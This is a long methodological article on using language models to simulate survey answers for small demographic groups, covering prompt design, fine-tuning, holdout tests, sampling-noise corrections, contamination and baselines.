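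A test by the survey company Verasight provides some evidence that language models reproduce polls they saw in training. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that a simulation came within about 2 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and on which party people would support for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A model that remembered polls would produce this pattern, but so would one that relied on party stereotypes, since party predicts views of Trump better than it predicts most opinions. Separating the two explanations requires questions whose results were not public when the model's training ended.

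The evidence that models rely on stereotypes is more direct. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft, compared answers from a range of models with real answers to 30 policy questions from a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans. They found that the models relied heavily on a persona's party and showed much less sign of using other traits accurately. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the median error was 9 points for the whole sample and 29 points for Republicans. Republicans were about a quarter of the sample, so their larger error is hard to see in the overall figure.

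Sometimes the persona makes hardly any difference. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, asked three models to describe what people with various traits might think about 16 questions from the World Values Survey. On half the questions, the models produced the same view whatever the trait, such as support for video surveillance in public places. Asking the models to reason step by step did not make their predictions clearly more accurate.

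Park and colleagues found the same tendency in Claude Opus 5.5. For a subset of 200 participants, simulations based on demographics gave the same answer as a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time, but the same answer as the real person only 61% of the time.

### Choosing the traits and building the personas

The prompt has to include the traits that define the group. If it includes nothing else, every persona is identical, and the replies differ only because the model's word choice is partly random. Adding other traits, such as education, region and religion, lets the personas differ as real members of the group do.

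Adding some details to the prompt helps a lot. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of the European Social Survey in which stating the country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, though the gain varied considerably between questions. Shor and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulations got worse without party and ideology, which is a drawback of leaving out party to avoid stereotypes. Party has to be included when simulating Black Republicans, since it is part of the group's definition.

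The added traits should be distributed as they are among real people in the cell. If the survey has a few respondents in the cell, a researcher can copy their profiles. If it has none, the best source is a table of how the traits combine, such as census data, supplemented by a larger survey for party and religion. Drawing each trait separately, as in random silicon sampling, is easier but produces implausible combinations. Ready-made personas save work but may leave out part of the group. In the Korean study, for example, all the "teenagers" were nineteen.

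Another option is to build personas from records of what people have written or done. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that such personas helped when they contained enough evidence about behaviour and when the researchers assigned them to the correct demographic group. Errors in inferring people's demographics from the records put personas in the wrong groups. The study tested only groups defined by a single trait, and each further trait adds another chance of a wrong assignment.

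### Reading out the answer

The simplest format uses one persona per call to the model:

> You are a 71-year-old Black woman in Georgia. You are a Republican, a Baptist and a high-school graduate. How much do you worry about paying your bills: a lot, a little or not at all? Reply with one of these answers only.

The researcher repeats this with other personas and counts the replies. But the model may give the most likely answer for each persona, which would make the most common view look more common than it is, as in the earlier example of high earners.

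A second format asks for the group's whole distribution at once:

> Imagine 1,000 Black Republicans over 65 in the United States. How many would say they worry a lot about paying their bills, how many a little, and how many not at all? Give three whole numbers that add up to 1,000.

Asking the model how 1,000 members of the group would answer takes one call, and the response can show disagreement within the group, though the 1,000 people are only a way of asking for percentages.

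A third format stops just before the answer, and the researcher reads the probability of each possible next letter:

> I am 71 years old. I am Black, and in politics I am a Republican. Asked whether I worry about paying my bills (A) a lot, (B) a little or (C) not at all, I choose option

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.09, B 0.36 and C 0.45, with the remaining 0.10 on words that don't answer the question. Dividing each option's probability by their total of 0.90 gives shares of 10%, 40% and 50%. Not every provider makes these probabilities available, and the option letters can affect them. Shor and colleagues cite research in which models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". Shuffling the options removed this bias, but the answers then became close to random.

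How the prompt introduces the persona also matters. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used answer-letter probabilities to compare three versions. The first stated the trait as the answer to an earlier survey question, the second stated it as a first-person sentence ("I currently reside in the South"), and the third told the model to answer as if it lived in the South. They scored each version by Wasserstein distance, which accounts for both how many answers must move along the scale and how far.

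With Meta's Llama-3-70B, the average distances were 0.138, 0.143 and 0.209. Giving every option an equal share would have given a distance of 0.178. The model could therefore do better or worse than an uninformed guess for the same trait, depending on the phrasing.

Researchers can also let the model reply freely, then convert the text into a rating. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a system that compares each reply with reference statements for the points on a scale. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, it ranked products by people's intention to buy them about 90% as reliably as repeating the surveys would. Ranking products is easier than estimating the share of a small group that holds an opinion.

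### Repeating, reordering and changing the model

Running the same prompt several times shows how much of an estimate is due to chance. The number of runs worth doing depends partly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the replies are nearly identical, so extra runs add almost nothing. At higher temperatures, extra runs make the average more stable but don't correct the model's bias.

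Some tests suggest that the details of the prompt hardly matter. *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (Sinacola, Pachot and Petit, 2025) tested several wordings with Mistral-7B, a small open model, on questions from the World Values Survey. The model correctly predicted between 36.7% and 39.3% of individual answers, depending on the wording, and changing the temperature had a similarly small effect.

However, accuracy for individuals can stay the same while the estimate for the group changes. Suppose 50 of 100 people favour a policy. With one prompt, the model predicts that 70 favour it, including all 50 actual supporters, and with another it predicts 30, all of them actual supporters. Both prompts give the right answer for 80 people, but their estimates of support differ by 40 percentage points.

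Shor and colleagues tested overall estimates directly by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 random orders, without changing the wording. The lowest and highest estimates of support differed by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the policy, and by at least 10 points for 13 of the 30 policies. Estimated support for one abortion policy ranged from 21% to 41%.

These are the extremes of 100 attempts. The standard deviation across orders was about 2 points for a typical policy, so two orders chosen at random would usually differ by only 2 or 3 points. Some of that difference may be randomness in the replies, which a researcher could measure by running one order repeatedly. Newer models may also be less sensitive to order than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a researcher who uses a single order can't tell whether it is an extreme one. Ten orders with 100 personas each cost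 the same as one order with 1,000 personas, and they also show how much the estimate varies with the order.

Changing the model can matter more than changing the prompt. On yes-or-no questions, Sinacola and colleagues found accuracies from 53% to 71% across nine models, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for the highest. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, matched them at just under 72% after training on 1% of the survey, or roughly 940 people. The researchers, who work for a company called Emotia, point out that the language models needed no training answers.

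Newer models are not always more accurate. Shor and colleagues averaged the median errors for Democrats, independents and Republicans, weighted by the size of each group, and found an error of 22 points for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 16 for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Sinacola and colleagues found that versions of Llama 3 without its usual content restrictions predicted about 5 percentage points more answers correctly, but the gain shrank to 2 points with Llama 3.1. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that a fast way of producing samples with GPT-5.4 did at least as well as a slow one, though both differed meaningfully from human samples.

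With so many options, a researcher could keep adjusting the method until the estimate looked plausible. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of these decisions: the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the traits, and the method of sampling from the answer scale. Three options for each would produce 81 versions of the same estimate. Fixing the choices in advance prevents a researcher from picking the version they prefer, and running several versions shows how much the estimate depends on those choices.

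### Giving the model real people's answers

A prompt can include real survey answers as well as traits. Simmons and Savinov (2024), in *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, tested this with GPT-3.5 on 220 cells from the ANES. The model had to predict each cell's average rating, from 0 to 100, of 11 groups such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party.

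In one experiment, the prompt included some of the cell's own ratings and the model estimated the rest. In another, the prompt included complete sets of ratings from people in other cells. Adding examples reduced the average error in both experiments. However, as the prompt included more of a cell's own ratings, the error kept falling for White respondents but eventually rose for Black respondents.

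Examples from other cells also helped White respondents more. Simmons and Savinov suggest that this happened because they chose examples at random from data in which about three quarters of people were White. Choosing examples that resemble the target might help, but it can also make estimates worse. When Suh and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B the five survey questions most similar to the target question, along with the group's answers, the average distance between its estimates and the real answers rose from 0.138 to 0.166.

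Park and colleagues collected far more information about each person. An AI system interviewed their 1,052 participants aloud for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers removed the target questions from the survey answers in the prompt, and dropped GSS questions that duplicated ones from the interview. Accuracy rose considerably:

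| Basis for predicting a person's GSS answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Removing a random 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Combining interviews and surveys narrowed the gap in accuracy between ideological groups from 7.9 points to 5.2, although interviews alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. Three of the researchers cofounded the simulation company Simile, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

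*Digital twins* are also simulations of particular people. Olivier Toubia and colleagues created Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building them, from more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies that compared answers from members of that panel with those of their twins, simulated with GPT-4.1.

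Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers were about 75% accurate, where 100% means no distance between the twin's answer and the person's. Random answers scored 63%, and personas with only demographic traits did about as well as the twins. The detailed information helped distinguish one person from another, but the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2.

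The average matters more than the correlation for estimating a group's opinion. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and the additional information did not reduce this error. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins were about as accurate as a sample of ten people. If this were also true within a small group, thirty real respondents would give a better estimate than the twins.

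Park and colleagues got a better result for averages. Their error was 0.16 standard deviations using interviews and surveys, compared with 0.31 using demographics. Their target questions were mostly about social attitudes, which the interviews and surveys also covered, while the twin studies included new experiments on topics such as luxury goods and privacy. The model may matter too, since Park and colleagues saw a smaller improvement with the older GPT-4o.

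Neither approach can fill an empty cell, because both begin with real members of the group. They are more useful for a thin cell, where a researcher could interview thirty Black Republicans once and then simulate their answers to later questions. Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only those thirty people's answers, so the margin of error would still be about 18 points.

### Training the model on survey results

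*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by continuing its training on chosen examples. Suh and colleagues created SubPOP, a dataset with 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and the answers of 22 groups, each defined by one trait. They fine-tuned four models to match each group's full distribution of answers. The training penalised a model most for giving a low probability to an answer that many people in the group had chosen.

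Suh and colleagues then tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew waves and 133 from the General Social Survey. On the Pew questions, fine-tuning reduced the average distance from the real answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative. For Llama-3-70B, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Two samples of real respondents differed by about 0.031, so most of the remaining distance was the model's error. They estimated that one of the smaller models, Mistral-7B, would need 25 times as much training data to reach a distance of 0.07.

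They also tested groups that were not among the 22. For four age bands, which were absent from the training data, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed an average of 45% of the gap between its original error and the difference between two human samples. The average for the groups used in training was 47%. When given levels of education it had not seen, the fine-tuned model also predicted more similar opinions for neighbouring levels than for distant ones. It had not shown this pattern before fine-tuning.

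However, a model can still be trained on answers from members of a group it has not seen. Older Americans' answers were part of the training figures for Republicans, Southerners and other groups. The model lacked a separate set of answers labeled "65+".

Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers to the target questions and tested it on the other participants. It predicted 75.2% of individual answers correctly when given interviews and surveys, but only 62.2% when given demographics alone. This is compatible with the SubPOP result, because a model can learn the distribution of opinion in a group without being able to predict which member holds which view.

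Suh and colleagues defined every group they tested, including the unseen ones, by a single trait. A model could do well on older people and on Republicans by learning a separate shift in answers for each, and still be wrong about older Republicans if the combination has an effect of its own. Suh and colleagues list combinations of identities among the questions their work leaves open.

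## Designing a test with real groups held back

A *cell holdout* directly tests whether a method works for groups like older Black Republicans. A researcher hides the real respondents in one such group, or cell, from the method, has it estimate their average opinion, and compares the estimate with their actual answers. But rare groups provide few respondents, so their average answer can itself be far from the group's true average, which can make a good method look bad or a poor one look best.

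### Finding enough members of a rare group

A census would be an ideal benchmark, but Kawano, Parker and Li (2026), in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*, point out that censuses cover few variables and go out of date. Censuses rarely cover opinions, so the benchmark usually has to be another survey.

An *oversample* recruits more members of a group than a random sample would contain. It gives the cleanest benchmark, but it is expensive. If 1% of adults belong to the group, interviewers have to screen 40,000 random adults to find 400 members. Recruiting only in places where members are concentrated costs less, but it misses those who live elsewhere and may think differently. Voter files can help with Black Republicans because a few states, including Florida and North Carolina, record both race and party, but the resulting sample represents only registered voters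 in those states.

Very large surveys may already contain enough members of a rare group. The Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of Americans, interviews around 60,000 people in an election year. At the rates in Pew's waves, about 180 to 700 of them would be Black Republicans, though far fewer would be Black Republicans over 65. The data are free, but only part of the questionnaire goes to everyone. Most respondents also come from opt-in panels, where careless answers can put people into a rare group by mistake.

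Researchers can also combine several smaller surveys at little cost if different people answered the same question in each. The main risk is that opinion changed between surveys. If support rose steadily from 40% to 50% over five years, the pooled figure would be about 45%, and a method that correctly put current support at 50% would appear to be 5 points off.

When no list of a group's members exists, researchers sometimes use *respondent-driven sampling*. They pay a few known members to recruit acquaintances from the group, then pay those recruits to do the same. People with many contacts in the group get less weight because more recruiters could have reached them. This is fairly cheap, but it misses isolated members. Friends also tend to think alike, so 400 interviews can contain much less information than 400 independent ones. The method suits a close-knit immigrant community better than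 older Black Republicans, who may not know one another.

A researcher with none of these could add up the cell estimates and compare the total with a reliable national figure. Dong and Li (2026) warn in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators* that this check can expose a bad method but can't show that a method works for small groups. For example, a method that gave every cell the national average would pass.

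### Choosing what to hide

The test should hide the answers that the method will lack in real use. If the target is a thin cell, the method will have some respondents from it, so the test should hide only part of a comparable cell. If that cell has 400 members, a researcher could give the method 30 and keep 370 for scoring. If the target is an empty cell, the test should hide everyone in the comparable cell.

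Holding out part of the sample can favor a different model than holding out a whole group. Dong and Li simulated 50 surveys of women's literacy in Zambia's ten provinces and compared a standard partial-pooling model with one that pulled every province's estimate too close to the national average. The standard model scored better in every survey when they hid a fifth of the sampled households at a time, but the over-pooled model scored better in all 50 when they hid a whole province at a time.

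The over-pooled model made little use of a province's own respondents, so its predictions got only slightly worse when those respondents were removed, while the standard model's got much worse. Hiding whole provinces therefore led to the wrong choice of model for provinces that had respondents, though it is still the relevant test for a province that has none.

A test for groups with no respondents can hide progressively more of the data. The mildest version hides one cell, or combination of traits. Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman (2023) call this leave-one-cell-out in *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction*. If the hidden cell is Black Republicans over 65, the data still include younger Black Republicans, older Black Democrats and older White Republicans. A regression can use them to estimate how each trait shifts opinion and the extra effect of each pair of traits.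 The hidden cell resembles a sampling zero, a combination that the survey missed by chance.

Leave-one-level-out is a harder test because it hides every cell that shares a trait value, such as everyone over 65. With no respondents left to show how opinion shifts at that age, a standard MRP model treats older people as average. This resembles the problem of estimating opinion in a group the survey never covered, such as people too young for its panel. Kim, whose Korean study hid one cell at a time, describes removing a whole age band as a harder test that he did not run. An intermediate version would hide Black Republicans of every age. Researchers could still estimate the separate effects of race and party from the remaining data, but not the extra effect of combining them.

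Hiding a whole survey year removes every current answer, so the method has to forecast. If a scandal lowers support for a policy by 8 points in every group, all the estimates will be 8 points too high, however well the model captures differences between groups. Someone who wants this year's opinion but has only last year's survey faces a similar problem. When opinion changes little, however, last year's answers from the same cell may be an excellent guide, and the errors may be smaller than when an age band is hidden. To make the test reliably harder, the researcher has to hide the target group in the earlier years as well.

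A language model that receives only a description of the group gives the same estimate whether the researcher hides one cell or a whole year of respondents, because it doesn't use their answers. The regression's estimate usually gets worse as the researcher hides more data, so the choice of holdout can determine which method does better in the test. If the prompt includes real answers, or the researcher has fine-tuned the model on them, the hidden respondents' answers have to be removed from the prompt and the fine-tuning data too.

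A test can also hold back questions instead of people. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave language models each respondent's answers to 28 questions from a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict the answers to 14 others. This is a good test of whether a model can use a person's answers to predict their opinions on a new topic, but it doesn't test whether the model can estimate the opinion of a group with no respondents. The prompts also included the population's distribution of answers, which nobody would have for a question that no survey had asked.

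Sometimes a researcher has only a published share and its standard error, with no individual answers to divide. Kawano and colleagues study a technique called *data thinning*, which uses random noise to split one published estimate into two independent ones. For example, a cell of 300 people might have a published share of 45% and a standard error of 2.9 points. Data thinning could split this into an estimate of 46% for the method to use and an estimate of 41% for scoring it. The first is as precise as a sample of 240 people and the second as a sample of 60. Their average, weighted by those sizes, is the original 45%.

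Data thinning requires the sampling error to be roughly normal and the standard error to be correct. The error is not roughly normal in a cell of thirty people with a share near 0% or 100%. If the standard error is too small, the two estimates are positively correlated, so the one given to the method contains information about the one held back to test it.

### Subtracting the benchmark's own error

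Even a perfect simulator would not match the benchmark exactly, because the benchmark is a sample. The error it would show is the *noise floor*. If 50% of a cell's members favour a policy and a survey reaches 30 of them, the observed share has a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. A perfect simulator would miss the observed share by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, so the noise floor for this cell is about 7 points.

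The noise floor is higher for smaller cells, so a method can seem least accurate for rare groups even when it is equally accurate for all groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found this pattern in their raw results, but it disappeared once they allowed for sampling noise.

For squared error, the correction is simple. Write *s* for the simulated share, *p* for the cell's true share and *p̂* for the share among its *n* respondents. The observed miss combines the simulator's error with the sample's:

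*s* − *p̂* = (*s* − *p*) − (*p̂* − *p*)

Squaring this and averaging over repeated samples gives

average of (*s* − *p̂*)² = (*s* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

The product of the two errors averages to zero because the survey estimate is right on average and the simulated share does not depend on which people the survey reached. The last term is the sampling variance, and subtracting it leaves the simulator's squared error.

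The true share *p* is unknown, so the researcher has to use *p̂* instead. On average, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is too small by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*, and dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* compensates for this exactly:

corrected squared error = (*s* − *p̂*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1).

If the simulated share is 62% and 50% of the 30 respondents agree, the squared difference is 12² = 144. The estimated sampling variance is 0.25/29, or 86 in squared percentage points. Subtracting it leaves 58, which corresponds to an error of 7.6 points instead of 12.

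If the simulated share were 53%, the result would be 9 − 86 = −77. The estimate of a squared error can be negative when the sample share happens to be close to the simulated share, even though the true squared error can't be. The researcher should keep the negative values when averaging over cells, because replacing them with zeros would make the average too high. With weighted data, the researcher should use the survey's own estimate of sampling variance instead of the simple formula.

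This correction assumes that the benchmark respondents had no influence on the estimate. That is true when the researcher has hidden the whole cell, but not when the researcher has split a thin cell's respondents between the method and the benchmark. If the 30 people in the cell happen to include too many supporters, both parts will tend to have too many. A method that follows the cell's respondents closely will then look more accurate than it is.

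Dong and Li correct for part of this problem and put an upper limit on the rest. If the gap between two methods' scores is below the limit, the comparison is inconclusive. For a single cell, the limit is

2 × √(2 × *V* × (*V*₁ + *V*₂)),

where *V* is the variance of the direct estimate and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the variances of the two methods' estimates. In a cell of 30 with a standard error of 9.1 points for the direct estimate and 4.4 for each method, the limit is about 160 squared points. The direct estimate's own mean squared error is only 83, so a gap of 160 between two reasonable methods is very unlikely.

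Adding more cells doesn't help much, because the limit for a set of cells is the average of their individual limits. A separate sample of the same group solves the problem, because its errors are unrelated to those of the first sample and the simple correction works again.

Absolute error and total variation distance need a different approach, because sampling noise doesn't simply add to them. Researchers often use the *split-half method*, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos did with the Pew cells. This method divides a cell's respondents into two random halves, measures the distance between the halves' answers, and averages this over many divisions. Both halves represent the same group, so the distance between them comes entirely from sampling noise.

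The split-half distance is larger than the noise floor for the full cell. Each half has only half the respondents, and both halves are noisy, so their difference has twice the standard deviation of the full cell's error. With 30 respondents and opinion evenly divided, the halves differ by about 15 points on average, while a perfect simulator would miss the full cell by about 7. The researcher should therefore divide the split-half distance by two. Otherwise, a simulator with considerable error of its own could seem to have reached the noise floor.

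### How many respondents a test needs

Measuring one group's opinion with a 95% margin of error of 5 points takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 384 respondents. With that sample, a simulated estimate that is off by exactly 5 points has only about a 50% chance of falling outside the margin of error, because sampling error is as likely to narrow the observed gap as to widen it. Raising the chance of detecting the error to 80% takes roughly twice as many respondents.

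| Size of error | Respondents for a margin of that size | Respondents for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 196 |
| 5 points | 384 | 785 |
| 3 points | 1,067 | 2,180 |

Few surveys include 785 members of a rare group, so a test usually has to combine many cells and questions. A corrected squared error from one cell of 30 respondents is almost useless by itself. If the true error is 5 points, the corrected value averages 25 but has a standard deviation of about 150. Averaging over 200 independent cell-question pairs reduces the standard deviation to about 11, which gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point error.

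Ten questions answered by the same thirty people are not ten independent tests, because if those thirty are unusually conservative for their group, the benchmark will be off in the same direction on many of the questions. A researcher can account for this when calculating the uncertainty of the average by resampling respondents, with each person's answers kept together, instead of resampling individual answers.

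Pooling makes typical errors measurable but hides how they vary. A root mean squared error of 5 points could mean that a method is off by 5 points in each of 100 cells, or by 3 points in 90 cells and 13 points in the other ten. If those ten are all cells of people whose party is unusual for their race, the pooled figure understates the error for Black Republicans. Separate averages for families of similar cells would reveal this if each family had enough cells.

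Dong and Li found a difference of this kind when they compared two standard models of women's literacy using a real survey from Zambia. The comparison was inconclusive over all ten provinces. But in Lusaka and Copperbelt, the provinces with the highest literacy, one model pulled the estimates too far toward the average, and the other was clearly better.

The largest error in any cell also matters, especially to someone who will publish figures for every group. The method with the smallest average error may not have the smallest worst error, as Kim found in Korea. But the worst observed error is particularly sensitive to noise. In 100 cells of 30 people, drawn from groups whose opinions are evenly divided, a perfect simulator would miss at least one observed share by 23 points or more about 80% of the time. To interpret a worst error, a researcher can simulate the worst error a perfect method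 would produce with the same cell sizes, then check whether the real method's was larger.

### Questions the language model can't have seen

A language model's training data may include a survey's published results, even when the prompt leaves out the held-back respondents' answers. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it can make the model look more accurate than it would be on new questions.

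The safest precaution is to generate the simulated answers before the survey begins and store them with a date. If the survey is already over, the next best option is to use questions asked after the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. The researcher should also turn off web search and use a dated version of the model, because a provider can replace the model behind a general name with one with a later cutoff.

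*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), Verasight's fourth report on synthetic samples, describes a test with newly collected answers. Polling and market researchers submitted questions in December 2025. Verasight put them to 2,000 American adults and had GPT-5.2 answer in the role of each respondent. Across 52 single-answer questions, the simulated share choosing an option was wrong by 14.5 points on average. Sampling noise with 2,000 respondents would produce an error of only about 1 point, so nearly all of this was the model's error. The average error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care.

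Morris and Leff do not state GPT-5.2's training cutoff, and a newly asked question can closely resemble an older one with published results. Pairing new questions with older ones on similar subjects can help detect contamination. If the model does much better on the older ones, memorization is a likely explanation.

The questions in each pair should divide the parties about equally, so that the effect of party can't be mistaken for the effect of memory. In the Verasight test, the error was only 2.5 points on whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests, a strongly partisan question.

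Old questions can also make a model look worse than it is. If a survey dates from 2017 and the prompt omits the year, the model may describe more recent opinion. Stating the date reduces this problem, although it may also make a published result easier to recall.

### Baselines and rules set in advance

Every test should include the overall average as a baseline. If a group's true support is 43% and national support is 40%, the national figure is off by only 3 points, so a simulation that is off by 7 points is less accurate than assuming the group matches the country. If a method can't beat this baseline, the test gives no evidence that it captures anything useful about the group.

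The additive prediction is harder to beat than the overall average because it uses the separate shifts for race, party and age. A language model that beats the overall average but not the additive prediction may capture something about Republicans and about older people, but nothing extra about older Republicans. MRP is the most demanding of the three baselines. It shows how accurate an estimate could be using only the remaining real respondents, so replacing it with a language model is justified only if the model is more accurate.

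The researcher has to calculate all three baselines without the hidden respondents. Suppose 100 people in a survey share a trait, and 30 of them are in the hidden cell. If support is 60% in the cell and 40% among the other 70, average support among people with the trait is 46% with the cell included and 40% without it. Using 46% would base the additive prediction partly on the responses it is supposed to predict.

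Ku and colleagues show how much baselines can change the interpretation of a result. Their best language model predicted 52.1% of the hidden answers correctly, only about 5 points better than always choosing the most common answer (46.6%) or using a regression on demographic traits (47.0%). A random forest got 58.3% right, but it had trained on about 960 respondents from the same survey, while the language models had not trained on any. On the question of Taiwan's independence or unification with China, the random forest got 56.1% right and the language models averaged 23.3%.

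Even well-chosen baselines won't help if the researcher keeps changing the prompt until the language model beats them. *Preregistration* prevents this by placing a dated plan in a public archive before any scoring. The plan should name the cells, questions, exact prompts and model version. It should also state how to treat refusals, which error measure decides the result, and how large a difference has to be to matter. Kim's plan, for example, set that threshold at 1 point.

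Before preregistering, the researcher can try different prompts on one set of cells and choose the best. The preregistered test then uses other cells. Scores from the first set don't count as evidence, because with enough attempts some prompt will do well on those cells by luck.

### Why hiding one person at a time can mislead

Using MRP as a baseline requires choosing a version of it, often by *leave-one-out cross-validation*, which predicts each respondent's answer from everyone else's and adds up the scores for those predictions. Standard software can approximate this without refitting the model thousands of times. But Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) warn that choosing an MRP model by these scores can lead to the wrong choice when the aim is to estimate a group's answers.

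A large error in a model's estimate for a group has little effect on the accuracy of its predictions for individuals. If 50% of a group say yes, a model that gives each member a 50% chance of saying yes has an average squared error of 0.25 per person. A model that gives each member a 60% chance is 10 points off for the group, but its average squared error is only 0.26. The two are close because nearly all of the error comes from differences between individuals that neither model can predict.

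Kuh and colleagues simulated 100 populations in which four traits differed in how strongly they affected people's opinions and their chances of joining the sample. They compared 15 models, each with a different set of traits. Omitting the trait that strongly affected both opinion and participation biased the population estimate, but omitting one that strongly affected only opinion did the estimate little harm.

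The best and worst models for the whole population also had the best and worst leave-one-out scores. But models that omitted the first trait scored slightly better than models that omitted the second, even though those omitting the second were much better. Weighting the scores to match the population helped only a little.

For small groups, the best model varied from one group to another, and leave-one-out scores did not reliably identify it. The scores did somewhat better in a second experiment, which compared two ways of pooling an ordered trait. There they agreed best with the true ranking in the smallest groups, where the choice of pooling mattered most. The scores can therefore help with some choices, but a good score is weak evidence that a model suits a particular small group.

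In a similar simulation, Kennedy and colleagues hid whole cells and scored the estimate for the group instead of the predictions for its members. They added up the cells' errors, weighted by population, and then squared the total, so that errors in opposite directions could cancel as they do in a real group estimate. The scores ranked the models correctly but made all of them look more accurate than they were. Kennedy and colleagues advise using the scores to choose between models, not to state how large a model's error is.

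### Cells too small to check

All these tests measure accuracy in cells with enough respondents to provide a benchmark. Rennard and Xypolopoulos, for example, scored only cells with at least 20 respondents. Cells below such a threshold are not a random selection. Some combinations of traits are rare because few people with one trait choose the other, and those who do may have unusual opinions. Others look rare because their members seldom answer surveys, and these people may also have written less of the text that language models are trained on.

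Giving a method data from only 30 people in a cell of 400 shows how well it works with a small sample, but the group itself is still fairly common. A researcher can also look at how the corrected error changes with cell size. If it rises from 4 points in cells of 400 to 6 in cells of 100 and 8 in cells of 30, it would be rash to expect an error below 8 points in an empty cell. An error that doesn't change with size is more encouraging, but the pattern may not continue below the smallest cell that anyone can check.

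For cells with no respondents, Kennedy and colleagues propose comparing each model with a trusted *reference model*. They tried this on simulated samples that contained only 29% of the population's cells on average. The method ranked the models sensibly when the reference model included all the relevant traits, but not when it omitted one that affected both opinion and participation. In a real empty cell, the comparison can show only how closely two models agree, and both may be wrong.

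## Checking whether the model combines several identities

A holdout test measures how far a simulated group's answers are from the real group's, but not whether the language model used every trait in the prompt. If a prompt describes Black Republicans over 65 and the model answers as it would for any Republican, the estimate may still be close on questions where race and age hardly matter, but it may be badly wrong on others.

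Rennard and Xypolopoulos designed their August 2026 study to check whether models combine several identities. They used 15 waves of Pew's panel from 2017 to 2021, each with 67 to 128 multiple-choice questions, and calculated how all 1,791 groups with one to three traits and at least 20 respondents actually answered. Eight language models then estimated how 1,000 members of each group would answer. These estimates and various checks produced 21 million simulated distributions.

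### One trait at a time

The models made large errors even when the prompt contained only one trait. Much of the detailed analysis concerns GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. On a question about paying bills, high earners' real answers differed from the public's by a total variation distance of 22%, but their simulated answers differed by 55%. On a question about job worries, Hispanic respondents' real answers differed from the public's by 23%, but the simulated difference was zero.

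| Trait | Average real difference from the public | Average simulated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Race | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Party | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| Gender | 3.9% | 7.4% |

GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled the effects of party and gender but got the average size of the race and religion effects about right. Party had the largest simulated effect on 12 of the 15 topics. Among real respondents, religion had the largest effect on most topics, race did on crime and the economy, and party did only on the political topics.

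### Comparing one trait with two

The main test compares the model's errors for a combined group with its errors for each trait separately. Suppose a question has three options, and the simulated shares are off by +10, −10 and 0 points for Black respondents and by 0, −10 and +10 for Republicans. If real opinion is roughly additive, a model that used both traits should add the two sets of errors for Black Republicans, giving +10, −20 and +10. If the errors are instead +1, −10 and +9, they nearly match those for Republicans.

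Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured the resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of errors have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. In the example, the similarity is 0.91 with the sum and 0.996 with Republicans alone, so the single trait fits better. They repeated this comparison for every two-trait group and question, using whichever single trait fitted better.

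The single trait won 78.4% of the contests for GPT-4o-mini and between 75% and 82% for the other seven models. Picking the better of two single traits after seeing the result inflates these figures. To measure by how much, the researchers constructed artificial errors from GPT-4o-mini's real single-trait errors and the random variation between repeated runs. The single trait won 40.3% of the time when they added both traits' errors and 84.3% when they used only one trait's errors.

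GPT-4o-mini's result is therefore (78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3), or 87% of the way from perfect addition to total collapse onto one trait. Calibrating each model with its own random variation put all eight between 83% and 95%. The second trait may still have had a small effect, because the contest can't distinguish a trait the model ignored from one it gave very little weight.

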